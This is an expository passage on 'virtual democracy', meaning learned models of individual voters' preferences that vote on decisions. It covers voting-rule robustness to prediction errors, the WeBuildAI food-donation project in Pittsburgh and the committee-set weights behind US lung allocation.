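Noothigattu and colleagues tested whether these distortions change decisions by comparing the summary's choice with a Borda vote among the individual models. Computing every voter's ranking probabilities would have taken too long, so they repeatedly picked a voter at random, drew one ranking from that voter's model and applied the Borda count to the resulting ballots. Across 3,000 test cases, the two methods chose the same winner 98.2 percent of the time with two alternatives and 95.1 percent with ten. In simulations with five alternatives, ten features and known weights, agreement rose to 93.9 percent as the number of voters grew.

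Averaging therefore seldom changed the winner in these tests, though many of the cases may have been easy ones, where nearly everyone agrees and almost any method of aggregation gives the same answer. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, trained a separate Moral Machine model for each of 197 countries and found that randomly generated alternatives usually produced very similar preferences across countries.

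The 98.2 percent measures how closely the summary matches the models of the voters, not the voters themselves. The summary could match the models perfectly even if every model misrepresented its voter. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they could test the learning step on simulated voters but not on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows what the actual 1.3 million voters would choose together.

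*Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas* (2022) makes the missing comparison on a small scale. Mohsin, Kang and colleagues asked 673 people who should get the only life jacket on a plane that is about to crash. In 28 cases, a group of about 25 people ranked the same three candidates, and in one further case all 673 ranked the same four. This let the researchers compare the result of the real rankings with the one the individual models predicted, without any summary step.

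Depending on the learning method, the models predicted the group's Borda winner in 38 to 62 percent of the 29 cases and its plurality winner in 34 to 62 percent. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The test was small, and the models were weak to begin with, correctly predicting only 62 to 65 percent of individuals' unseen comparisons. Every method got the case with 673 voters right, which fits the idea that errors cancel in large groups, but that is only one case. The results don't show how well the Moral Machine system would match real votes, but they do show that its 98.2 percent can't be taken as an estimate of that.

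Noothigattu and colleagues considered the sampling procedure in their Moral Machine test too slow for a car, but a fixed sample of voters would take much less computation. If the designers drew 10,000 voters in advance, scoring ten alternatives for all of them would take 2.3 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in a few thousandths of a second. A head-to-head result from a random sample of that size is normally within about one percentage point of the full count. Speed alone therefore does not justify merging all the voters into one model.

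### Using several summaries instead of one

As a compromise, Noothigattu and colleagues propose replacing the single average with a small number K of summary models. This mixture could represent the two hostile camps separately. But they note that someone has to find a good algorithm for constructing it, and that their theorem no longer identifies the winner, so aggregation might become slow again.

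Later work has made progress on the first obstacle. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) defines mixtures of K Plackett–Luce models whose values depend on the alternatives' features. Each ranking comes from one of the K models, so the groups can weigh the same feature in opposite ways. Many researchers have simpler needs, and a single list is still used as a yardstick. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by their distance from one aggregate human profile of nine numbers.

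Chandak and colleagues avoided the first obstacle by grouping people by country, which Kim and colleagues had found to improve predictions, and building a model for each of 197 countries. To test whether the aggregation method mattered, they generated 100 decisions, each with 100 alternatives chosen because the countries disagreed on them. Each country's model voted for the alternative it ranked highest. For comparison, they trained one combined model on an equal number of answers from every country.

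The combined model chose the same alternative as a simple count of the countries' votes in 84 percent of the decisions. Although it was trained on equal amounts of data from each country, it mostly followed the largest bloc instead of blending their views. Chandak and colleagues also tried five rules that aim to give each group of voters a fair share of decisions over time. These rules agreed less often with the combined model and the simple count, and spread satisfaction more evenly across countries.

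A car's computer can easily count 197 votes, so the second obstacle is not serious at this scale. But rules that divide decisions among voters over time need a record of who got their way before, and separate cars would have to share that record. When separate models cast the votes, different rules again produce different decisions from the same ballots, so the designers have to choose a rule.

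## Which voting rule should count votes that are only predicted?

Ballots predicted by models of individual voters contain mistakes, and Kahng and colleagues argue that this should guide the choice of voting rule. They imagine two elections with the same voters, one counting the voters' true rankings and the other counting the predicted ones. By their test, a good rule is very likely to give the same collective ranking in both. The test fits the aim of virtual democracy, which is to match the real voters' result, but it doesn't measure whether that result is good.

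### A model of prediction errors

To apply the test, one needs to know what kinds of mistakes the models make. Kahng and colleagues use the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less probable with each pair of alternatives that it puts in the wrong order:

P(predicted ranking) = φ^d / Z

Here d is the number of reversed pairs, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1. Near 0, the prediction is almost always perfect, and at 1 every ranking is equally likely. If φ is 0.5 and a voter's true ranking is x, y, z, the predictions have these probabilities:

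| Predicted ranking | Reversed pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0 | 8/21 |
| y, x, z | 1 | 4/21 |
| x, z, y | 1 | 4/21 |
| y, z, x | 2 | 2/21 |
| z, x, y | 2 | 2/21 |
| z, y, x | 3 | 1/21 |

The rows add up to a probability of 14/21, or 67 percent, that the prediction keeps x above y, and 16/21, or 76 percent, that it keeps x above z. Neighbours in a ranking are more likely to swap places than alternatives that are further apart.

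Statisticians normally use the Mallows model when there is one true ranking and every ballot is a noisy copy of it. Kahng and colleagues instead give each voter a separate true ranking and attribute the noise to the learning algorithm. They think the model fits well because the algorithm learns from pairwise comparisons, so its mistakes are reversed pairs.

The next step is to find φ. In the food-donation project, the models predicted about 90 percent of comparisons correctly, but this figure doesn't determine φ unless we know how far apart the compared alternatives were. Kahng and colleagues therefore suppose that the accuracy β was measured between a voter's first choice and the alternative in position κ, and they prove that

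β = κ / (1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1) / (1 − φ^(κ−1))

If the compared alternatives are neighbours (κ = 2), the formula reduces to 1/(1 + φ), and 90 percent accuracy gives a φ of 0.11. The same accuracy gives a φ of about 0.71 when κ = 10, and 0.80 when the alternatives are 14 places apart, which is about the average distance between two random entries in a list of 40. Accuracy of 90 percent is therefore compatible with both nearly perfect and very noisy ballots. Kahng and colleagues don't suggest that real test questions have this form, and they look for results that hold for any κ.

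Another reason not to rely on accuracy alone is that models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in how well they preserve the overall pattern of agreement and conflict. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) found this in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, which compared models that fill in missing votes on online deliberation platforms.

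### What the Borda count guarantees

The first theorem of Kahng and colleagues concerns the average Borda score, the average number of points an alternative receives per ballot. If the true averages of two alternatives differ by enough, the predicted ballots reverse their order with probability at most ε^n, where n is the number of voters. ε can be as small as one likes, but a smaller ε requires a larger gap. The required gap also grows slightly faster than κ.

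The proof first shows that, on a single ballot, the chance that an alternative falls s or more places below its true position is at most φ^s/(1 − φ). The same limit applies to rising. When φ is 0.5, each extra place halves this limit. For an alternative's average score to fall by s, its falls across all n ballots must add up to at least n × s places. The errors are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance of such a large total shrinks exponentially as n grows. Two alternatives can change order only if the leader loses at least half the gap between their average scores or the other gains at least half.

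The bound is useful only when the gap is large enough. With 100 voters, a φ of 0.5 and a gap of 14 points, the chance of a reversal is less than one in a million billion. With a gap of 12 points, the bound is greater than 1 and so guarantees nothing. When φ is 0.8, the gap must be about 62 points, which is impossible with only 40 alternatives.

The gap matters because the Borda count can also go wrong systematically. Suppose 100 voters rank 40 alternatives. All of them put y fifth, while 90 put x first and 10 put x last. The true averages are 35.1 points for x and 35 for y. When φ is 0.5, an alternative in first place falls by one place on average because it can only move down, while one in fifth place can move either way, so its average position changes less. The expected averages on the predicted ballots are about 34.3 for x and 34.8 for y, so the order nearly always reverses, and adding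 voters makes the reversal more certain. A majority vote between the two would still favour x, because x is above y on about 80 percent of the predicted ballots.

### How a clear majority gets reversed

The second theorem covers every rule that returns the ranking formed by the head-to-head majorities whenever those majorities contain no ties or cycles. Copeland's rule does this, and so does the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots.

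Kahng and colleagues prove that none of these rules is robust. For any φ between 0 and 1 and any set of three or more alternatives, they construct an electorate whose majorities are large and free of cycles. With enough voters, the predicted ballots almost certainly produce majorities that are also free of cycles but form a different ranking, so every rule in the family returns the wrong ranking.

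A small case shows how this happens. Of 100 voters, 55 rank the alternatives x, y, z and 45 rank them y, z, x. The parameter φ is 0.5, as in the table above. Among the 55, the prediction keeps x above y with probability 14/21. Among the 45, who have y two places above x, it wrongly puts x above y with probability 5/21. The expected number of predicted votes for x over y is therefore

55 × 14/21 + 45 × 5/21 = 36.7 + 10.7 = 47.4

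The other figures follow in the same way:

| | True ballots | Predicted ballots (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer x to y | 55 | 47.4 |
| Voters who prefer x to z | 55 | 56.9 |
| Voters who prefer y to z | 100 | 66.7 |
| Borda points for x | 110 | 104.3 |
| Borda points for y | 145 | 119.3 |
| Borda points for z | 45 | 76.4 |

The true majorities rank the alternatives x, y, z, and the predicted ones rank them y, x, z. Errors often reverse the preference of x's supporters, who put x only one place above y, and less often that of y's supporters, who put y two places above x. The majority therefore loses more votes to errors than it gains from them. In an electorate like this, any true majority for x of up to 61 percent disappears in the predictions. Even when φ is only 0.11, majorities of up to 54 percent disappear.

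More voters make the problem worse because chance plays a smaller part. The probability that y gets an outright majority over x rises from about 68 percent with 100 voters to 96 percent with 1,000 voters in the same proportions.

The Borda count puts y first on both the true and the predicted ballots. With 100 voters, it keeps y ahead of x about 87 percent of the time, and with 1,000 it almost always does. The first theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the true averages differ by only 0.35 points. The Borda count does well here because it takes into account how far apart each voter places x and y.

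But 55 of the 100 voters prefer x to y. Anyone who believes that the majority should prevail will think the Borda count gives the wrong answer even when the predictions are perfect. Its robustness only makes prediction errors less likely to change that answer. A rule that ignored the ballots and always returned the same ranking would always pass the robustness test. Robustness can therefore help us choose between rules that are acceptable on other grounds, but it doesn't show that a rule's results are right.

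### How often reversals happen

The theorems don't show how common reversals are in ordinary elections. Kahng and colleagues simulated the Borda count with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. They drew the voters' true rankings around one shared ranking, then repeatedly drew predictions around each voter's true ranking, using the same φ for both. When φ was 0.3 or less, the predictions never reversed any pair. Above 0.3, reversals were rarer the further apart the two alternatives' scores were. The closest pairs were reversed less than 1 percent of the time when φ was 0.4, about 10 percent of the time at 0.5 and about half the time at 0.9.

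In another version, half the voters came from a group with the opposite ranking. Many alternatives then had almost equal scores, and even at 0.4 the predictions reversed the closest pairs about 40 percent of the time. Since 90 percent accuracy can correspond to a φ of 0.7 or 0.8, the error-free runs may not resemble the food charity's situation. These simulations tested only the Borda count, so they can't show that it does better than other rules.

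*A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) compares voting rules when each ballot is replaced with one drawn from a Mallows model around it. The study simulated elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates and measured how much noise was needed to push the original winner's chance of winning below half. When the voters' rankings scattered around a single shared ranking, Copeland's rule and the Borda count had the most robust winners, and plurality the least robust. Copeland's rule belongs to the family that fails in the second theorem, so that theorem describes a worst case rather than what usually happens.

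Boehmer and colleagues found that the winners under both rules became much more fragile when they split the voters into two opposed camps of about equal size. They regard this as an advantage, because a small difference in camp size decides such an election, so its winner should not look secure.

They also found near-ties in real contests, such as the 2007 Formula 1 championship. They treated each race as a voter that ranks the drivers, then randomly swapped drivers in neighbouring places. With an average of five swaps across all the races, the champion lost the title 22 percent of the time.

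The comparison has a different result with another kind of error. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) simulated elections in which every ranking was equally likely at the start, then replaced a small share of the ballots with completely random ones. The table shows how often this changed the winner among four candidates. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes.

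| Voting rule | 1% chance of replacing each ballot | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 7.8% | 25.1% |
| Borda count | 8.4% | 25.5% |
| Kemeny | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 10.3% | 29.5% |
| Copeland | 15.9% | 31.2% |

Copeland's rule is now last, and plurality is about as stable as the Borda count. Ties may explain part of the change for Copeland's rule. It often produces them, and Boehmer and colleagues counted a candidate who tied for first place as still winning. Heilman conjectures that the Borda count is the most stable rule among those that give every candidate an equal chance, give no voter much influence and never elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. Without the limit on influence, the most stable rule is to let one voter choose the winner.

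The evidence on rules for electing a committee is mixed. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017) found that a version of the Borda count was the most robust to small changes in the ballots, while rules designed to represent different groups were more vulnerable. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) found nearly the opposite when it used language models to predict how residents of Aarau, Switzerland, would choose among projects for public funding in a real vote. Two rules that aim at proportional representation reproduced the result of the human ballots better than funding the most popular projects did. One of them, the method of equal shares, tends to fund more projects, which raises its score on the study's measure of similarity. Its lead shrank but did not disappear when the study compared equal numbers of winners.

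### When errors are not independent

Both theorems of Kahng and colleagues assume that the errors are independent across voters and centred on the truth, so that each voter's true ranking is the single most likely prediction. The guarantee for the Borda count depends heavily on both assumptions. If every model ranks an alternative two places too low, that alternative's average score falls by two points, however many voters there are.

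Recent studies of language models suggest that errors are often not independent. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) found that about 85 percent of individual predictions were right, but the predicted vote shares of some demographic groups were off by 10 percentage points or more. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows that shared errors can leave majority voting with an error rate that adding more voters cannot remove.

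One response is to make no assumption about how errors arise. In *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025) study rules that receive voters' real rankings and a possibly unreliable prediction of how much each voter values each alternative. They work out exactly how much protection against bad predictions a rule must give up to benefit more from good ones. Virtual democracy is harder because the rankings themselves are predictions, so the system has no real ballots to rely on when those predictions are wrong.

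*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) also uses no error model. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues randomly split the voters into two halves, apply each candidate rule to both, and choose the rule whose two results disagree least, averaged over many splits. They consider only anonymous and neutral rules, since otherwise a rule that always returned the same ranking would win.

The most consistent rule varied from one dataset to another. For rankings of proposals to use a large radio telescope, the Borda count was among the best and the Kemeny rule was notably worse. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule gave the same ranking for both halves of the data on every split tested, but it was not the same rule in every election. On Formula 1 results, the sport's own recent points systems were more consistent than the Borda count.

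Berker and colleagues also generated ballots from a Mallows model centred on one true ranking, and the Kemeny rule did best. Its output is the standard statistical estimate of the true ranking in that setting. Kahng and colleagues show that the same rule can fail when the noise follows a Mallows model centred on each voter's own ranking. So the best rule under Mallows noise can depend on whether the voters are all estimating one correct answer or hold different values.

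The designers of a virtual democracy could run this splitting test on their predicted ballots to see how much the result depends on which people they recruited. The test would not reveal an error that all the models share, because that error would appear in both halves.

### Judging rules by welfare

Kahng and colleagues count any departure from the true result as a failure, however little it matters to the voters. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) instead measures how much welfare a rule can lose. The measure, called distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total welfare to the total welfare a rule achieves from limited information. Each voter assigns every alternative a value between 0 and 1, but the rule sees only noisy rankings from a Plackett–Luce model.

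By this standard, the Borda count and Copeland's rule have the same guarantee, which does not get worse as the number of alternatives grows. Suppose the noise is low enough that a voter ranks an alternative worth 1 above one worth 0 about 99.3 percent of the time. In a very large electorate, both rules achieve at least about a fifth of the best possible welfare. With 40 alternatives, plurality can achieve as little as about a nineteenth.

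If voters instead rank the alternatives without noise, the Borda count and Copeland's rule have no such guarantee, and plurality has the best guarantee of any deterministic rule. Noise helps Borda and Copeland because it reverses weak preferences more often than strong ones, so the size of a majority gives information about how strong voters' preferences are.

The case against majority rules is weaker on this view. In the example with 55 and 45 voters, the errors caused Copeland's rule to choose y instead of x. Every voter ranks y first or second, while 45 rank x last. If each Borda point stood for one unit of welfare, the mistake would have raised total welfare from 110 to 145. Someone who cares about welfare could accept that reversal, but not someone who believes the majority is entitled to its choice.

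Designers may also choose a voting rule for reasons other than error or welfare. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) has a jury of learned preference models vote on a language model's possible answers. It mainly uses instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of an existing answer does not change the result.

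## Has it worked with people who must live with the results?

The food-donation project behind the theorems of Kahng and colleagues involved 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call the charity when they have food about to expire. A dispatcher at the charity chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe spending a year building a voting system for these decisions with people who run or use the service.

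On a busy day, each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. Dispatchers often chose an organisation that was convenient, or one they remembered because it had received food recently. As a result, 20 percent of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations, which nobody had intended. The charity wanted an algorithm that would lighten the work and spread the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against distance. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but it tends to favour the better off because donors are often in wealthier areas. Volunteers are harder to find for longer trips to needier places.

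### Who voted, and on what

The system had 23 voters: three employees, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donor organisations. The three employees were the only charity staff who oversaw donation matching. The others had replied to an email from the charity, and the researchers paid them $10 an hour.

In earlier interviews, people connected with the charity had explained what they considered a fair allocation. The researchers kept the factors that came up most often and had reliable data:

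- travel time from donor to recipient
- the number of people the recipient serves
- the poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood
- the number of weeks since its last donation
- the number of donations it received in the past three months
- whether the donated food is a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

They left out the recipient's address and type of organisation because these might hint at its clients' race, gender or age and lead to biased answers.

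In the first session, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of randomly generated recipients while thinking aloud. The researchers then fitted the same linear Thurstone–Mosteller model that Noothigattu and colleagues had used for driverless cars. This model could not represent everyone's views, because several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, and a linear model can only favour larger or smaller ones. Nonlinear models could represent this preference but predicted slightly less well, because they had more weights to estimate from the same few answers.

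### Choosing between two models of oneself

In a second session, 15 participants wrote their own scoring rules. They gave points for each factor and adjusted the points after trying a few comparisons. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing the rule that size should not matter. Afterwards, 13 participants chose to answer another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

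Each of the 15 then chose which of their two models should vote for them. The researchers labelled the models X and Y to hide which was which. They drew graphs of both and went through every test question on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their written rule.

Fourteen of them had also answered 50 new comparisons as a test. The learned models predicted an average of 83 percent of each person's answers (ranging from 56 to 94 percent), and the written rules 78 percent (68 to 92 percent). The learned model did better for ten people, the written rule did better for three, all volunteers, and the two tied for one. For one volunteer, the learned model was right only 56 percent of the time, little better than chance, while the written rule was right 80 percent of the time. Each question is worth two percentage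 points, so differences of a few points mean little. The timing favoured the learned models, because many participants had retrained them after writing their rules.

The average of 83 percent is lower than the roughly 90 percent that Kahng and colleagues cite when they argue that the Borda count tolerates prediction errors. The ballots in this project may therefore have been noisier than the 90 percent figure suggests.

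The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rule over the learned model, even though the rule predicted only 76 percent of his answers to the comparisons and the model predicted 90 percent. He didn't trust those answers, and thought policy should follow from principles rather than from judgments about single cases. A model that reproduces a person's answers more accurately doesn't represent that person better if they don't stand by the answers.

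The way the researchers asked also changed some people's answers. Comparing two recipients reminded one employee of her daily work, so she focused on travel time. When she wrote a rule, she gave more weight to income and poverty. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. Her vote would have been more egalitarian if the project had used only written rules.

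### Giving some groups more votes

All but one of the participants thought a group's influence should depend on its role. They proposed how to divide the votes, and the researchers used the average of their proposals. Nearly everyone gave the staff the largest share because the staff know the whole operation. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the smallest share or one tied for smallest, because donors have no further part once the food leaves their premises.

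| Group | Voters | Share of 100 votes | Votes per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

The voting rule gave each group a fixed share of influence, so each employee had about as much influence as five recipient organisations. By design, this violates anonymity, the axiom that all voters count equally. One advantage of fixed shares is that a group can't gain influence by sending more people.

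In a weighted Borda count, a voter's points are multiplied by that voter's number of votes. Suppose all three employees, with 46 of the 100 votes between them, rank one recipient 12 places above another, while the other 20 voters rank it 10 places below. The employees' preference is worth 46 × 12 = 552 points and the other voters' preference is worth 54 × 10 = 540, so the employees win. The employee whose two models differed held 15 votes, so her choice between them mattered more than most people's.

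The vote used all 23 models, including those of eight participants who had left the study before the session in which people checked and chose their models. The eight who left included four of the six donors and three of the eight recipient organisations. Their unchecked models had about 20 of the 100 votes.

Participants generally liked the Borda count. Five appreciated that every recipient got a score, and four called the method democratic or something similar. But three had trouble thinking of any alternative, and one of them accepted the Borda count for that reason. In *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*, Kahng (2021) concedes that the staff may have liked the well-designed interface rather than the voting rule, and that another reasonable rule might have worked just as well.

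### What the dispatcher sees

When a donation arrives, the models rank every eligible recipient, and the system adds up the weighted Borda points. This takes about five seconds. The dispatcher then sees the top twelve recipients and chooses one. The screen shows each recipient's Borda score next to the highest possible score, which gives a rough idea of how much the voters agree. It also shows the average rank that each of the four groups gave that recipient.

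The screen highlights a factor in yellow if the recipient is in the top 10 percent of recipients on that factor, for example because its neighbourhood is among the poorest. The highlight depends on the recipient's figures, not the voters' weights, so it can mark a factor that had little effect on the vote.

Almost all participants were glad that a person made the final decision. One employee pointed out that a dispatcher might know that somebody at a recipient organisation "loves peaches and they make peach pies". Seven participants wanted the screen to show each group's first choice as well, because the top twelve often included none of these first choices. The Borda count can rank compromises above any group's first choice.

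Participants also saw graphs of each group's average model. All the groups favoured poorer neighbourhoods and shorter trips, but the staff gave much more weight than the others to travel time and the date of the last donation. One volunteer was troubled that the staff gave so little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because many people had built it, but she trusted the charity less.

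Her reaction was unusual. Every participant said that the charity's openness and its inclusion of several groups made the algorithm seem fairer, and eight came to view the charity more favourably. These opinions come from volunteers who had worked for months with the researchers who then interviewed them. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it, a reason that someone who only received its decisions would not have.

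The models also helped the staff before any votes took place. Employees discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips, but some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs just as much weight. One employee suspected that the charity mostly heard from people who complained.

### Comparing the vote with human dispatchers

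Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 donations that the charity handled between March and August 2018, with 380 eligible recipients. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 when one receives them all.

| | Human dispatchers | Vote of the 23 models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
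| Median number of donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to any one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate where donations went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance per donation | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The vote spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poorer neighbourhoods, yet the typical trip was shorter. The dispatchers' habits had evidently made the distribution less fair and the trips longer than they needed to be, so the charity could improve one without worsening the other.

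The comparison probably makes the algorithm look better than it should. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or didn't handle the type of food, but it didn't account for recipients declining donations, whereas real dispatchers had to find one that would accept.

The test also can't show how much of the improvement came from voting. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so an even distribution doesn't require a vote. The researchers did not test the alternative of using one formula with sensible weights. Since all the groups favoured short trips and poorer neighbourhoods, such a formula might have chosen many of the same recipients.

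### The people who eat the food

Everyone in the study was white except one Asian participant. Of the 16 who answered a survey about themselves, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of diversity to asking for volunteers in a city where most charity staff and volunteers are white, and they planned to recruit minority participants next.

The people who eat the donated food had no vote. The researchers explain that these people usually don't know where their food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them, with 24 of the 100 votes. A food pantry's employees know its clients, but the two groups' interests can differ. For example, a delivery that suits the pantry's schedule may contain food that its clients don't want. In 2021, Kahng still listed including the clients as future work.

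### What the charity uses now

Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system. They had built the screen into the charity's existing software, though participants tried it only on a researcher's laptop. In his 2026 lecture, Procaccia still presents the test on the 2018 donations and gives no results from daily use.

In 2024, dispatchers got a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits, part of the Food Rescue Hero software platform that 412 Food Rescue and other food charities use. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* credits research with Min Kyung Lee, the first author of *WeBuildAI*, with helping identify the relevant factors. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't accept the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are nearby or haven't received a donation for a while. The dispatcher still decides which organisation gets the food. The description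 doesn't mention models of individual people or a vote.

The new tool is closer to the staff's models than to the troubled volunteer's. It relies on the two factors that the charity's staff had weighted most heavily, distance and time since the last donation, and leaves out neighbourhood food insecurity, which resembles the factors she cared about. Food Rescue Hero says it left this out because the figures are not available everywhere its partners work, so using them would help some charities more than others.

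The tool seems to have spread deliveries more evenly. Food Rescue Hero (2024) reported an increase in donations to organisations that had received few, and Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, later wrote that deliveries to the least-served quarter of organisations had doubled. Neither account includes a comparison group. Organisations that received unusually few donations in one year would probably have received more the next year anyway, so the tool may have caused only part of the increase.

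Ridge, who works for Food Rescue Hero, argues that dispatchers should keep making the decisions because they know things that no database contains, such as whether a shelter is overcrowded on a rainy day. A vote among models would also leave out this information.

The charity has been willing to adopt other research. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes an algorithm that notifies the volunteers most likely to accept a delivery. In a randomised trial, the algorithm increased the share of deliveries that volunteers claimed. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that has sorted volunteers' comments for the charity since May 2025. Both tools make predictions that the charity can check, such as whether a volunteer takes a trip, but nobody can check in the same way whether a vote has found the right balance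 between need and distance.

### A fixed rule in Indiana

Psomas, a co-author of *WeBuildAI*, later worked on a similar problem without using a vote. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a system that finds food banks for lorry drivers in Indiana whose loads a customer has rejected. One employee had been doing this by hand, and here too a few recipients got most of the food. The system went into service in April 2024.

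Under its rule, the computer finds the food bank nearest to the driver's starting point and the one nearest to the destination, then picks whichever has received less food per person it serves. If that food bank refuses, the computer tries another, and after five refusals a person takes over.

The rule never makes a driver travel more than three times the length of the shortest route through a food bank. A driver could go to the nearest food bank, return to the start and then drive to the destination. The round trip is at most twice as long as that shortest route, and the direct drive is no longer than it, so the total is at most three times as long. Mertzanidis and colleagues prove that no rule with a lower limit can guarantee any useful degree of fairness. In simulations for Indiana, drivers travelled only 12 percent further than necessary on average, and the amount of food per person soon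 became almost equal across food banks.

The designers decided, without a vote, that fairness meant an equal share for each person who lacks food, and most of the remaining work was mathematical. That is reasonable when a charity accepts the goal. But the Pittsburgh staff had asked for help because they didn't know how to balance their goals, and they couldn't make that choice by proving a theorem.

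### Public comparisons behind the American lung score

The United States has used people's comparisons to help set a formula for allocating lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules that rank patients when a donor's lungs become available. From 2005 it used the Lung Allocation Score, for which Organ Donation Alliance (2024) gives this formula:

score = 100 × (P − 2W + 730) / 1,095

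W is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant, and P is the number during the first year after one. A patient who can expect 100 days without a transplant and 300 with one scores 76, while a patient who can expect 300 and 350 scores 44. The 2 in the formula is an ethical judgment, because it makes a day's difference in urgency count twice as much as a day's difference in survival after the operation.

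The old system also divided patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as a circle on the map, so a patient just outside the circle could fall behind everyone inside it. On 9 March 2023, a single composite score replaced these classes. According to Valapour and colleagues, the score adds to the medical components biological obstacles to finding a match (blood type, height and immune sensitisation), priority for children and people who have donated an organ, and the travel needed to deliver the lungs. Each component has a weight.

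Two kinds of evidence informed the weights. According to UNOS, the organisation that ran the network at the time, analysts first studied thousands of ranked patient lists to work out which preferences the existing policy implied. This method, called revealed preference analysis, resembles learning a person's weights from their answers, except that the answers came from the old rules, so it can show what those rules favoured but not whether they were right.

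The second method, the analytic hierarchy process, asked people to reconsider those judgments. Participants compared goals rather than patients, and said which goal mattered more and by how much. Suppose someone considers urgency twice as important as survival after the transplant, and each of these four times as important as ease of delivery. These answers are not quite consistent, because the first and last together imply that urgency is eight times as important as delivery. With three goals, a standard solution is to multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root and scale the results to add up to 100 percent:

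| | Against urgency | Against survival | Against delivery | Cube root of the product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 55% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 34% |
| Delivery | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 | 11% |

This is closer to the written rules in Pittsburgh than to the learned models, because people judge the factors directly. Judging factors directly can lead to different answers, as it did for the employee who favoured poorer recipients only when she wrote a rule. People who think about general goals may likewise choose different weights from people who compare two patients.

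### Who decided the weights

The network opened the exercise to the transplant community from 4 August to 1 October 2020, as part of a public consultation. OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) for 15 October records that the committee received the results and would use them to "inform" the new system. At the next meeting, six days later, committee members discussed their own views of the factors and prepared to take the exercise again, according to OPTN's summary.

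The committee then had a computer tool that let members change a weight and see how the order of patients on a list changed (OPTN, 2021). The committee also planned two rounds of modelling before it published a proposal. In August 2021, OPTN released that proposal, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021), for another round of public comment.

The network therefore set the weights, working from its committee's proposal. The public's answers were one source of advice alongside the analysis of past lists, the committee's own judgments and the modelling. No rule required the final weights to match the public's answers or limited how far the two could differ.

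The network ran a similar exercise for kidneys from 27 January to 23 March 2022. The 431 participants answered questions such as whether efficient placement mattered more than waiting time (OPTN, 2022). As with lungs, their answers could only inform a new score, which would still need modelling and consultation before it affected any patient.

### Voting on each case or setting a formula once

Both projects asked people for comparisons, but they used the answers differently. In Pittsburgh, 23 models voted on each donation, so the disagreements between them could affect every decision and remained visible on the screen. The lung system uses one list of weights for every patient, like the single summary model for driverless cars, except that a committee chose the weights instead of a computer averaging them.

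Like that summary model, the lung formula is stable, which means one patient's withdrawal never changes the order of the others. Under the Borda count, it could. A food pantry that misses one delivery can hope for the next, but a patient waiting for lungs would have good reason to object if someone else's withdrawal moved them down the list.

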